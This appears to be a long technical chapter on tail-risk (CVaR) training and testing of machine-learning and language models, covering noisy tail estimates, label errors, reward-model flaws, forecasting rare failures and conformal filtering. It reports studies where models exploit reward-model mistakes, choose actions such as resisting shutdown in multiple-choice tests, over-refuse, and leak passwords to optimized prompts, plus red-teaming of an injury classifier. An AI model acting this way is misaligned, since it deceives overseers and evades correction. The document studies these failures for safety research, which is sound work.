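A developer can give up average performance and get no protection in return. On the COMPAS reoffending dataset, CVaR training lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars to follow an erratic driver. The car trained on its worst 1% of episodes did worse in that 1% than a car trained for average performance. The CVaR formula was correct both times, but training failed because of the cases, labels and scores that went into it.

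### Too few cases in the tail

With 10,000 training cases and α = 1%, CVaR is the average loss over about the worst 100. The other 9,900 only help to locate the threshold, so the effective sample size is αn rather than n. Mansouri shows that when losses lie between 0 and a maximum B, the error in an estimate of CVaR can be of the order of B/√(αn), which here is 10% of B, compared with 1% for the mean. Mansouri also shows that replacing one case can move the estimate by B/(αn), which here is 1% of B and a hundred times as far as it can move the mean. To estimate this CVaR as accurately as the mean, a developer needs about a hundred times as many cases.

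This noise leads to overfitting, because training selects parameters with a low measured CVaR, and some measurements are low by luck. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true CVaR of 20, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 15. The developer would choose that model, and its apparent improvement would disappear on new cases. In Mansouri's formula, going from 100 candidates to 200 raises the error by about 6%, while halving α raises it by 41%.

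A large neural network can memorize a hundred tail cases, after which reweighting them changes little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore needed early stopping or stronger regularization to make group DRO work. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if a network has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, methods that repeatedly reweight the training cases produce a model close to the one from ordinary training.

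The problem is worse when losses have no maximum. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the mean of L^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ allows more extreme losses. Up to a constant, the shortfall from the best attainable CVaR is then at most

(1/α) × (d log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ))

where d measures how flexible the class of models is. Moving from α = 5% to α = 1% makes this bound five times as large. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the shortfall takes four times as many cases at λ = 1 and eight times as many at λ = ½, and no other training method has a better rate in general.

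Mulumudi and colleagues also construct an example in which one model has a lower true CVaR than another, but changing a single record can change which one CVaR training picks. The probability of such a change falls only slowly as the dataset grows. At λ = ½, their lower bound on this probability falls about tenfold when the dataset grows a hundredfold.

One remedy is to cap very high losses during training, with a cap that rises as the dataset grows, so that a single record can't dominate. But a cap of 100 treats a loss of 10,000 the same as a loss of 100, and distinguishing between them may be the reason for using CVaR. Another remedy is to train with a larger α than the one of interest, so that more cases count as part of the tail. The need for enough tail cases may explain why worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the dataset of faces, peaked at values of α far above the smallest group's 0.8%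 share.

### Mislabelled cases

A model that gives the right answer incurs a high loss when the label is wrong. Suppose 0.5% of labels are wrong and all of those cases land in the tail. They get 0.5% of the weight in ordinary training, 10% in CVaR training at α = 5%, and 50% at α = 1%. The model then learns to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

In their study of DORO, Zhai and colleagues tested whether such cases cause the instability of tail-sensitive training. They started with 5,049 training cases from COMPAS, removed the 200 with the highest losses under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. The accuracy of models trained with CVaR and chi-squared DRO had fluctuated from one pass to the next on the original data, but it was stable on the reduced data. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but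 both DRO methods lost a lot of accuracy and became unstable again. The label-flipping test provides stronger evidence than the removal test, because removing the hardest fifth of a dataset also removes hard cases with correct labels.

During training, DORO sorts the losses in each batch, ignores the highest share ε as suspect, and calculates CVaR or the chi-squared objective on the rest. On CelebA, with ε = 1%, this reduced the standard deviation of CVaR training's average accuracy between passes from 11.5 points to 4.0. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy fell from 21.5 points to 16.8, still about twice the 8.6 points of ordinary training.

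DORO may discard real failures. Systems A and B each have two severe cases in 100, and DORO with ε = 2% ignores both cases in each system. A's remaining losses are all 1 and B's are all 2, so DORO prefers A, even though A's CVaR at α = 5% is about four times B's. Dangerous answers from a language model may be about as rare as labelling mistakes, and the size of the loss doesn't distinguish them.

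Zhai and colleagues prove a guarantee for DORO, but it is weak for small groups. If σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss, and every group makes up at least a share α of the data, then

worst-group loss ≤ the larger of 3 × (CVaR after discarding) and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) / α

At ε = 0.5%, the second term is about 1.1σ when α = 20%, but 21σ when α = 1%. A group with 1% of the data can't have a mean loss above 10σ under any training method, so the guarantee adds nothing when α = 1%.

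It would be better to have people check the labels of the examples with the highest losses. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.5%, which is about 800 of the 162,770 training images. A few people could check that many labels in a day or two, correct the wrong ones and keep the difficult cases in training.

### Lost successes

A system that learns by trial and error has to find out what works as well as what fails. Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which a short path and a long path lead to a target worth 16 points. Each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard watches the short path and takes a random number of points, 32 on average. This lowers the short path's average score by only 6.4 points, so the short path has the better mean. But in the worst 5% of trips along it, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path has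 a much better CVaR at α = 5%.

With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to take the long path. Each training step used 400 episodes and kept the worst 20. At one stage, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and all of these had a return of −32. The program weights each kept episode by how far its return falls below the threshold. If the 20 worst returns are all −32, the threshold is also −32, so every weight is zero and the parameters don't change. In some batches, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of these was among the worst 20, so training never used them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

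Training longer doesn't help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return, training with 400 episodes per step and α = 5% has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million steps. A larger batch makes escape even less likely, because its worst 5% more closely resembles the true worst 5%.

Their remedy starts with α = 100%, which is ordinary training, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training steps. Risk-averse RLHF uses a similar schedule. In the maze, gradual tightening alone produced an agent that took the short path, because the early phase rewarded good average performance. Greenberg and colleagues therefore added a program that creates more episodes with a guard and high payments, and corrects the weights for this oversampling. Oversampling alone also failed, because the agent still did not learn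 from its successes. With both changes, the agent learned the long path. In the driving simulation, the combination lowered the penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. Oversampling requires some control over the training conditions, which developers have in a simulator or when they choose the prompts for a language model.

Later methods use the good episodes instead of discarding them. *Return Capping* (2025) replaces every return above a cap with the cap, so a success still counts as better than a failure. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary controller with an adjustable one. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), this combination works mainly when the ordinary and cautious controllers take the same action in most situations.

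Pass-or-fail scoring can produce the same kind of plateau in a language model. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, CVaR at α = 5% stays at 1 even when training cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%. Once the rate is below 5%, CVaR equals the failure rate divided by 5%, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing the mean. CVaR over single answers is therefore no better than ordinary training unless the loss is larger for more harmful answers.

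### Errors in the scorer

In RLHF, the tail consists of the answers that the reward model scores lowest, which are not always the worst ones. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the reward model gives very low scores to 90% of them and, by mistake, to 2% of the harmless ones. About 69% of the answers with very low scores are then harmless. Training on the lowest scores would mostly steer the model away from acceptable behavior, which can cause over-refusal. The harmful answers that received good scores never enter the tail, so no choice of α will correct them.

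Reward models are probably least reliable on unusual answers, because most of the comparisons they learn from involve ordinary text. If one comparison in 1,000 includes a severe failure, a set of 100,000 has only 100 such examples. Fine-tuning then moves the language model towards answers that were not in the reward model's training data, and the language model can learn to exploit any mistake that gives those answers a high score. The risk-averse GPT-2 model exploited such a mistake when it continued a scathing film review by praising the acting, which the sentiment classifier rewarded.

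Scores can also go out of date during training. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that predict which tasks a system will do worst on, so that developers can concentrate training on those tasks without testing every one. Each update changes the system and can change the order of the tasks by difficulty. The paper's bound on the prediction error has one part that comes from limited data and another that is proportional to the size of the update. More data reduces only the first part. The researchers trained a predictor to forecast the risks after the next update rather than estimate the current ones, and they report more reliable rankings and better tail performance in simulated control tasks. Their predictor estimates task difficulty, not the harmfulness of answers, but a reward model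 trained once and then left unchanged faces a similar problem.

Developers can regularly have people judge new answers and retrain the reward model on those judgments. The judged answers should include high-scoring ones as well as low-scoring ones, because harmful answers that the reward model missed are among those with high scores.

### Failures missing from the data

Reweighting does little to reduce a kind of failure that has no training examples, as Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with typewritten digits showed. Developers have to find or create the missing cases, which is difficult, as the 2022 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood showed.

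The classifier, which had 304 million parameters, had to recognize story continuations in which a character was injured. After it was first trained on fan fiction, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier labeled harmless. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score. The three rounds added about 19,000 training examples.

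The final classifier was harder to fool than the original. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average, up from 13, and those without it needed 44, up from 20. But on 100,033 new, randomly drawn passages, of which 2,447 were injurious, the original and final classifiers each missed two injurious passages. The two intermediate versions missed two and three.

Two misses are too few to show whether the failure rate changed, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3% of injurious passages. Detecting even a halving of the rate would take roughly two million labelled passages. The attacks that fooled the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were there from the start and that three rounds of attacks had not found them.

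The team had aimed to build a system for which nobody could find an injurious output. It later concluded that the project had fallen well short of this aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, below even the very cautious cut-off of 0.18%. The classifier had also learned little from the adversarial examples. With a cut-off of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages, although people had labelled two-thirds of them injurious.

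The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the contractors' style. Contractors often reused a trick that worked, and most of their examples were borderline, such as an injury that the text only implied. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. They recommended collecting the most blatant failures and retraining after each of many small batches of attacks, so that attackers have to keep finding new methods. They also thought a larger model would have done better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what better-executed adversarial training could achieve, but it shows that attacks can become twice as hard without any detectable fall in the ordinary failure rate.

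### How to tell whether the tail has improved

Testers should draw new cases, run the old and new systems on all of them, and calculate each system's CVaR from its own worst results. Suppose a system fails at random on 2% of cases, with a loss of 50, and has a loss of 1 on the rest. If testers collect its failures and run the same system on them again, its mean loss on those cases falls from 50 to 1.98, although the system has not changed. A new system tested on the old one's failures would benefit in the same way.

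When a test finds only two or three failures, a single labeling mistake can change the result, so labels need more care than in an ordinary test. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each passage and a third settle any disagreement. Each day they also assigned contractors to attack a random classifier, without telling them which one it was. An adversarial test like this can uncover failures that random cases don't contain, but the attackers should use methods that weren't used in training. Otherwise the system may have learned only to recognize a familiar style of attack.

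A second scorer can show whether the model has learned to exploit the reward model used in training. If the tail improves according to that reward model but not according to people or an independently trained model, the gain is probably not real. Agreement between the two reward models is weaker evidence of a real gain, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. People should therefore read at least some of the answers behind the measured gain.

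Developers should also repeat the whole training process with different random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data. Zhai and colleagues ran CVaR training five times on CivilComments. The 95% confidence interval was ±0.8 points for average accuracy but ±4.4 points for worst-group accuracy, so a three-point gain in worst-group accuracy between two single runs is weak evidence of improvement. Developers should report every run, because the best tail score is partly due to luck.

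## How can failures too rare to appear in tests be estimated?

Developers can't judge whether tail-sensitive training was worth the loss in average performance unless they know how likely severe failures were before and after it. When failures are rare, counting them gives only an imprecise estimate. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. A higher failure rate would make this result less likely, so about 0.1% is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

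A failure rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish the two. To show with the same confidence that the system will fail no more than once in 10 million uses on average, testers would need about 30 million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, or the bound applies only to the test conditions.

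A single test shows only whether the model passed or failed. Testers can learn more by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, since even a small probability can be informative.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures in deployments much larger than the test. It uses p, the probability that the model's answer to a given query shows some unwanted behavior. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, p is 0.1%, although the model would almost certainly pass a single test.

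They convert each p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. Values of 0.01%, 1%, 50% and 99% for p give scores of about −2.2, −1.5, 0.4 and 4.6. A probability can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern. In many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold shrinks by a constant factor each time the threshold rises by one unit. If S(τ) is the share of queries with a score above τ, its logarithm then follows a straight line at the top of the range:

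log S(τ) = aτ + b

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw test queries, say 1,000, from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Measure p for each query and convert it to a score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1/1,000 of queries score as high as the first, 2/1,000 as high as the second, and so on.
4. Fit a and b to these ten points by least squares.
5. Set S to 1/n, which gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

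Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

If a = −2 and b = −8, the results are as follows.

| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | Corresponding p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.70 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | −0.55 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 1.76 | 84% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 95% |

With these values, −log p equals 54.6/√n, so a hundredfold increase in queries divides it by ten. A test of 1,000 queries might include no query that fails more than half the time, but a deployment with a million would probably include one that fails almost every time. The worst of n queries exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so Q(n) is not an upper limit.

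Testers can use the same line to estimate what share of queries have a p above some level, or the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

As with the model that fails on one output in 100 million, this chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each one. To save computation, the team measured p as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tests covered two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

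The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

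The advantage was larger in a test where p was the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence. The researchers forecast how often queries would exceed a threshold that almost none of them reached, such as a p of 50%. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six, compared with a factor of several thousand with the bell curve.

A more realistic test used actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the key word. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had a p above 50% but a later one did, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time and too low the rest of the time. These figures don't measure false alarms. The sampling also takes a lot of compute, since 100 answers to each of 1,000 test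 queries add up to 100,000 answers.

The last set of tests concerned ordinary use, in which developers often give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, for a job such as sales or medical advice. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely each made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose an unwanted action, such as resisting a shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. When no system prompt in the test set had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points and 18 points respectively. The forecasts covered only multiple-choice answers, not real actions.

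None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would require six. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if attackers learn from each refusal and try something new.

### Why forecasts are usually too high and sometimes far too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes where the forecast's errors come from. Even if the scores follow a straight line exactly, some error remains because the forecast depends on only ten scores, which vary by chance. The same scarcity of tail cases makes CVaR gradients noisy. The fitted line tends to be too flat, which makes very high scores look more common than they are. The paper's simulations imply that the fitted line exaggerates the growth of the worst score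 with n by about 32% on average.

Suppose the true line has a = −2 and b = −8, and testers use 1,000 queries to forecast the worst in 100,000. The average forecast is a score of about 2.8 (p = 94%), while the true Q is 1.76 (p = 84%). Forecasts therefore overstate the risk on average, which is safer than understating it. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low in only 34% of the misuse tests and 24% of the tests of single multiple-choice questions. An individual forecast can still be too low.

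A second source of error is curvature. The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with several scores on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They used samples of 5,000 to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The average forecast was too low for one score and much too high for others, especially those that seemed to have a ceiling. A method that works for one kind of failure may therefore not work for another.

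The most dangerous error comes from a rare type of failure that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. If ε is the share of such queries, m the number of test queries and N the number of later ones, the chance that the trick is absent from the test but present in deployment is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 later ones, this is about 90%. The line then describes only ordinary queries, so the forecast can be far too low. Adjusting the line afterwards can't fix the forecast, because two models with identical scores on ordinary queries may respond very differently to the trick.

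Testers can search for rare failures by optimizing prompts to cause them. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others if testers search in the wrong place. Another method, importance sampling, oversamples dangerous cases and then reweights the results to match how often those cases really occur, as Greenberg and colleagues did in their maze. This estimates the real failure rate only if the samples cover every region where failures occur, and testers may not know those regions in advance.

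### Fine-tuning for predictable failures

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune a model to make its failures easier to forecast. At each step, the program randomly splits a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and compares its predictions with the highest scores in the deployment set. The training loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors:

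loss = sum over ranks j of { wⱼ × (predicted score − actual score)² }

The ranks run from the highest deployment score down to about the highest test score, and the weights w give equal importance to each order of magnitude of deployment size. The program makes a new split every time because otherwise the model learns to raise its scores on the particular prompts in the test set, which improves the forecast only for those prompts.

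Making a model's rare failures predictable does not necessarily make them less likely. A model that fails on every difficult prompt, exactly as forecast, has a training loss of zero. In one demonstration, the model had to keep a password secret. Before fine-tuning, the forecast chance of it revealing the password on the worst prompt was 35%, and the true chance was 93%. After fine-tuning, both were about 98%, so the forecast had become accurate but the model was slightly less safe.

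To prevent this in their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum discarded any part of the gradient that would increase the risk on a prompt. They also penalized the model for losing performance or moving too far from its original behavior.

The first main experiment used the same password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. The loss measured the probability that the model would begin its answer with the password. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that a search program had optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three. The researchers fine-tuned on 33 passwords, tested on seven others, and repeated the experiment ten times.

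The typical error in the forecast for the worst prompt fell from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. The highest probability of leaking a password also fell, by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model not to reveal the passwords, reduced leaks by about as much. But it improved the forecasts less and changed the model's behavior on unrelated conversations more than 100 times as much.

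The gain in predictability was much smaller in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. In three runs, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 12 to about 9, a drop that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, a small network learned to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid without stepping on traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. A test set of 96 layouts had about a 14% chance of including one of these, compared with 95% for a deployment set of 1,920. The loss was regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. The comparison below covers 30 runs, and the correction in the last column is a linear adjustment to the forecasts.

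| Fine-tuning method | Worst regret, compared with the original network | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| For predictable failures | 1/3.5 | 14 times | 52 times |
| For low regret | 1/2.6 | 15 times | 26 times |

Average return on the original training tasks also improved. Correcting the original network's forecasts without fine-tuning reduced the squared error sixfold.

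Both experiments are easier than the real problem because the researchers already knew about the rare failure type and included it in the training pools. The results show that the benefit extends to new passwords and layouts, but they don't show whether it extends to undiscovered kinds of failure. The search program had also optimized its strings of text against the original language model, so a new search against the fine-tuned model might find others that work.

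### Controlling the tail during use

Developers can also measure losses during deployment and adjust the system as they go. Conformal methods use past errors to set a threshold that keeps errors within a stated limit, without assuming a particular probability distribution. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to CVaR.

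In their language-model experiment, a filter blocks every answer with a toxicity score above a setting λ. After each round, the program observes the loss L from the answers that got through and calculates

u = η + (L − η)₊ / α

This is the expression inside Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, where η is a trial threshold and α is the tail fraction. The program then changes the filter by a small multiple γ of the difference between u and the limit c:

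new λ = λ − γ × (u − c)

The filter becomes stricter when u is above c and more permissive when u is below c. The program also updates η after each round, using all the losses so far.

Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds,

CVaR of the losses that occurred ≤ c + C/√T

where C is a constant. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses within a fixed range, even if an adversary chooses it. It therefore still applies when users or attackers change their behavior, unlike a forecast from a fixed test set. It does require a safe fallback, such as giving no answer, and a loss measurement after every round.

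The constant can be large. If losses run from 0 to 1 and α = 5%, the proof allows an excess of more than 1 after 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing the allowed excess below 0.1 takes over a million rounds at α = 5% and a few tens of thousands at α = 15%.

The method did better than this in practice. With Llama 3.2-3B, a limit of 0.1 and α = 15%, CVaR settled close to the limit whether the toxicity of the answers was stable, rose gradually or jumped. A fixed filter, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the limit by blocking more than necessary. The experiment used a second toxicity classifier in place of human judges, so it doesn't show how well the method works with human ratings.

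The guarantee covers only the run as a whole. Chen and colleagues also used the method to divide an investment between shares and government bonds, with data from 1991 to 2025. CVaR over 180-day periods rose somewhat during the 2008 financial crisis and after the pandemic, but its long-run average stayed near the limit.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out a catastrophe in the next answer. Over a million answers at α = 5%, a single answer with the maximum loss raises CVaR by at most 0.00002. The filter becomes stricter only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Harm that the scorer misses doesn't affect the filter. The method doesn't guarantee that the system remains useful either, because it can meet the limit by blocking most answers.

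### Comparing two versions of a system

Counting failures rarely shows which of two versions is safer. If each version passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for both, yet one could still be far more dangerous than the other. Even if the old version fails three times and the new one never fails in the same number of tests, the difference could be due to chance. If two versions were equally safe and three failures occurred, there would be a one in eight chance that all three came from the old version.

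Measuring p on the same prompts for both versions is more sensitive. For example, it can show that the chance of failure on the hardest prompts has fallen from 1% to 0.01%, when one answer per prompt would probably show no difference.

Extrapolating from these measurements can reverse the ranking. Suppose the old version has a = −2 and b = −8, and the new one has a = −1 and b = −8. For the worst query in 1,000, p is 18% for the old version and 5% for the new one. For the worst query in a million, p is 95% for the old version and 99.7% for the new one. By this measure, the new version is safer only in deployments of up to about 3,000 queries.

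The forecasts are usually too high, but this bias largely cancels if the two lines have the same slope. If training has made the worst score grow more slowly with n, the forecasts exaggerate the improvement, because they overestimate more for the old version, whose worst score grows faster.

In the nearest test of such comparisons, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two language models would write the more effective attack within a fixed computing budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The test compared two attackers rather than two versions of the target, but both tasks depend on comparing extrapolated maximums. A modest difference between two forecasts is therefore weak evidence. Developers should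 repeat the forecasts with different sets of test queries and report how much the results vary.

Even a large fall in the forecast may not mean that the worst case has improved. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis implies that fine-tuning on ordinary prompts can lower the scores that determine the line, and therefore the forecast, while leaving a rare failure type unchanged. Developers should therefore test known rare failure types separately, with enough examples of each to compare the two versions directly.

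With conformal control, developers can instead run both versions on the same stream of requests with the same limit on CVaR, and compare how many answers the filter has to block. If the limit is strict enough for the filter to matter, both versions should end up with a CVaR close to it, so the difference between them will appear in the number of blocked answers.

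## When is it rational to give up average performance for protection against severe failures?

System A has a loss of 1 on 98 cases in 100 and 50 on the other two, while system B has losses of 2 and 10 in the same proportions. A has the lower average loss, but B has smaller losses in its worst cases. Even if these measurements are perfect, the choice between the systems depends first on whether the loss measures the full harm, so that a loss of 50 is 50 times as bad as a loss of 1.

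If the loss measures the full harm of each failure, the mean already accounts for severe failures. Replacing A with B raises the loss by 1 in each of 98 cases and lowers it by 40 in each of two, so it causes 98 units of harm to prevent 80. A developer who picks B because they gave the worst cases extra weight has counted the severe harm twice, once in the size of the loss and again in the weight.

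If the loss understates severe harm, tail weight can correct it. Suppose the true harm of the severe failures is k times the stated loss. A's mean is then 0.98 + k and B's is 1.96 + 0.2k, so B is better for any k above 98/80, or 1.225. In a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR at α = 5%, B is better once CVaR's weight ε exceeds about 1.2%. These two thresholds are nearly the same, because the weighted sum makes each case in the tail count for more than a case outside it by a factor of

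1 + ε / (α × (1 − ε))

This factor is about 1.23 at ε = 1.2% and 3.2 at ε = 10%. A developer who chooses the 10% weight to correct the loss is in effect claiming that the loss understates severe harm about threefold.

Many training losses understate how bad severe failures are. A reward model's scores reflect how consistently people prefer one answer to another, not how much better it is. Suppose people prefer a harmless answer to a rude one 95% of the time, and prefer it to instructions for making a poison 99.9% of the time. The reward model would then score the rude answer 2.9 points below the harmless one and the poison instructions 6.9 points below it, which treats the instructions as only 2.3 times as bad as rudeness.

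A developer who knows how bad each outcome is should make the loss reflect that and minimize the average loss. Giving extra weight to the tail, meaning the highest losses, is a cruder correction, because it multiplies the loss for a rude reply and the loss for instructions on making poison by the same factor if both fall in the tail. Extra weight makes most sense when developers know that the loss understates severe harm but don't know by how much.

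### Expected utility and risk aversion

The advice to minimize the mean comes from expected-utility theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, so a loss that states the full harm is utility with the sign reversed. The theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where outcome i has probability pᵢ and utility uᵢ. This allows some caution about money. If a second million dollars is worth less to you than the first, you can turn down a fair bet on a million. But once the utilities are fixed, only their average matters.

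*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses three bets to show how much expected utility theory leaves out. One bet on a fair coin wins 10 units of utility or loses 1. Another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning 5,499,999 that otherwise loses 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5, so the theory ranks them equally, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

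There are two main arguments for expected utility theory. The first starts from axioms about rational preference, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when both are combined with the same chance of some third outcome. The second is that people who maximize expected utility do better in the long run.

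The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that ordinary preferences violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, people can exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most refuse when they would be giving up certainty and accept when they would probably win nothing anyway. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences.

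The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such preferences can be rational. Her risk-weighted expected utility adds a function r, which represents how much a chance of doing better counts. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

value = worse utility + r(p) × (better utility − worse utility)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of improvement counts as only 25%, so worse outcomes have more influence. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people who value a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, but have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. If the popular restaurant is worth 10, the mediocre one 4 and no table 0, a person with r(p) = p values the gamble at 5 and takes it. A person with r(p) = p² values it at 2.5 and books the mediocre restaurant.

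Of the two systems, B is better whenever r(98%) is below about 97.6%. If r squares the probability, r(98%) is 96.0%, so even fairly mild risk aversion favours B, although the loss already includes the full harm.

The mixture of mean and CVaR is a special case of Buchak's theory, with

r(p) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × max(0, (p − (1 − α)) / α)

Pure CVaR fits less well. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019), which follows Buchak, requires a more probable event to have a higher weight. With pure CVaR at α = 5%, a chance of doing better has no weight until it exceeds 95%. If A's loss fell from 1 to 0 in 95 of its 98 ordinary cases, its CVaR would still be 20.6. It is hard to defend an attitude to risk under which removing the harm from 95% of cases is no improvement, which is a good reason to prefer the mixture.

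People are usually risk-averse. This doesn't prove that they are right to be, but it matters more when a developer makes risky decisions on their behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as a user's proxy, and so should copy the user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developer should set or tightly limit. The proxy model is plausible for booking a restaurant, but less so when failures would harm people other than the user, who may be far less willing to take the risk.

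### Many uses, and faults that copies share

Risk aversion about each answer can favor a different system than risk aversion about the total loss. Suppose a hospital network uses one of the systems a million times and severe failures occur independently. The total loss will be about 1.98 million with A and 2.16 million with B. Chance makes little difference to A's total, which has a standard deviation of only about 7,000. Even in the worst 5% of outcomes, A's total averages about 1.99 million, so a very cautious network that cares about the total should choose A. With fewer than roughly 4,500 uses, chance variation is larger relative to the total, and B has the lower CVaR.

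This long-run argument for the mean depends on failures being independent. Copies of one model have the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that a shared fault makes every use fail. A's total loss is then 50 million with 2% probability and 1 million otherwise. The CVaR per use is 20.6 for A and 5.2 for B, the same as for a single use.

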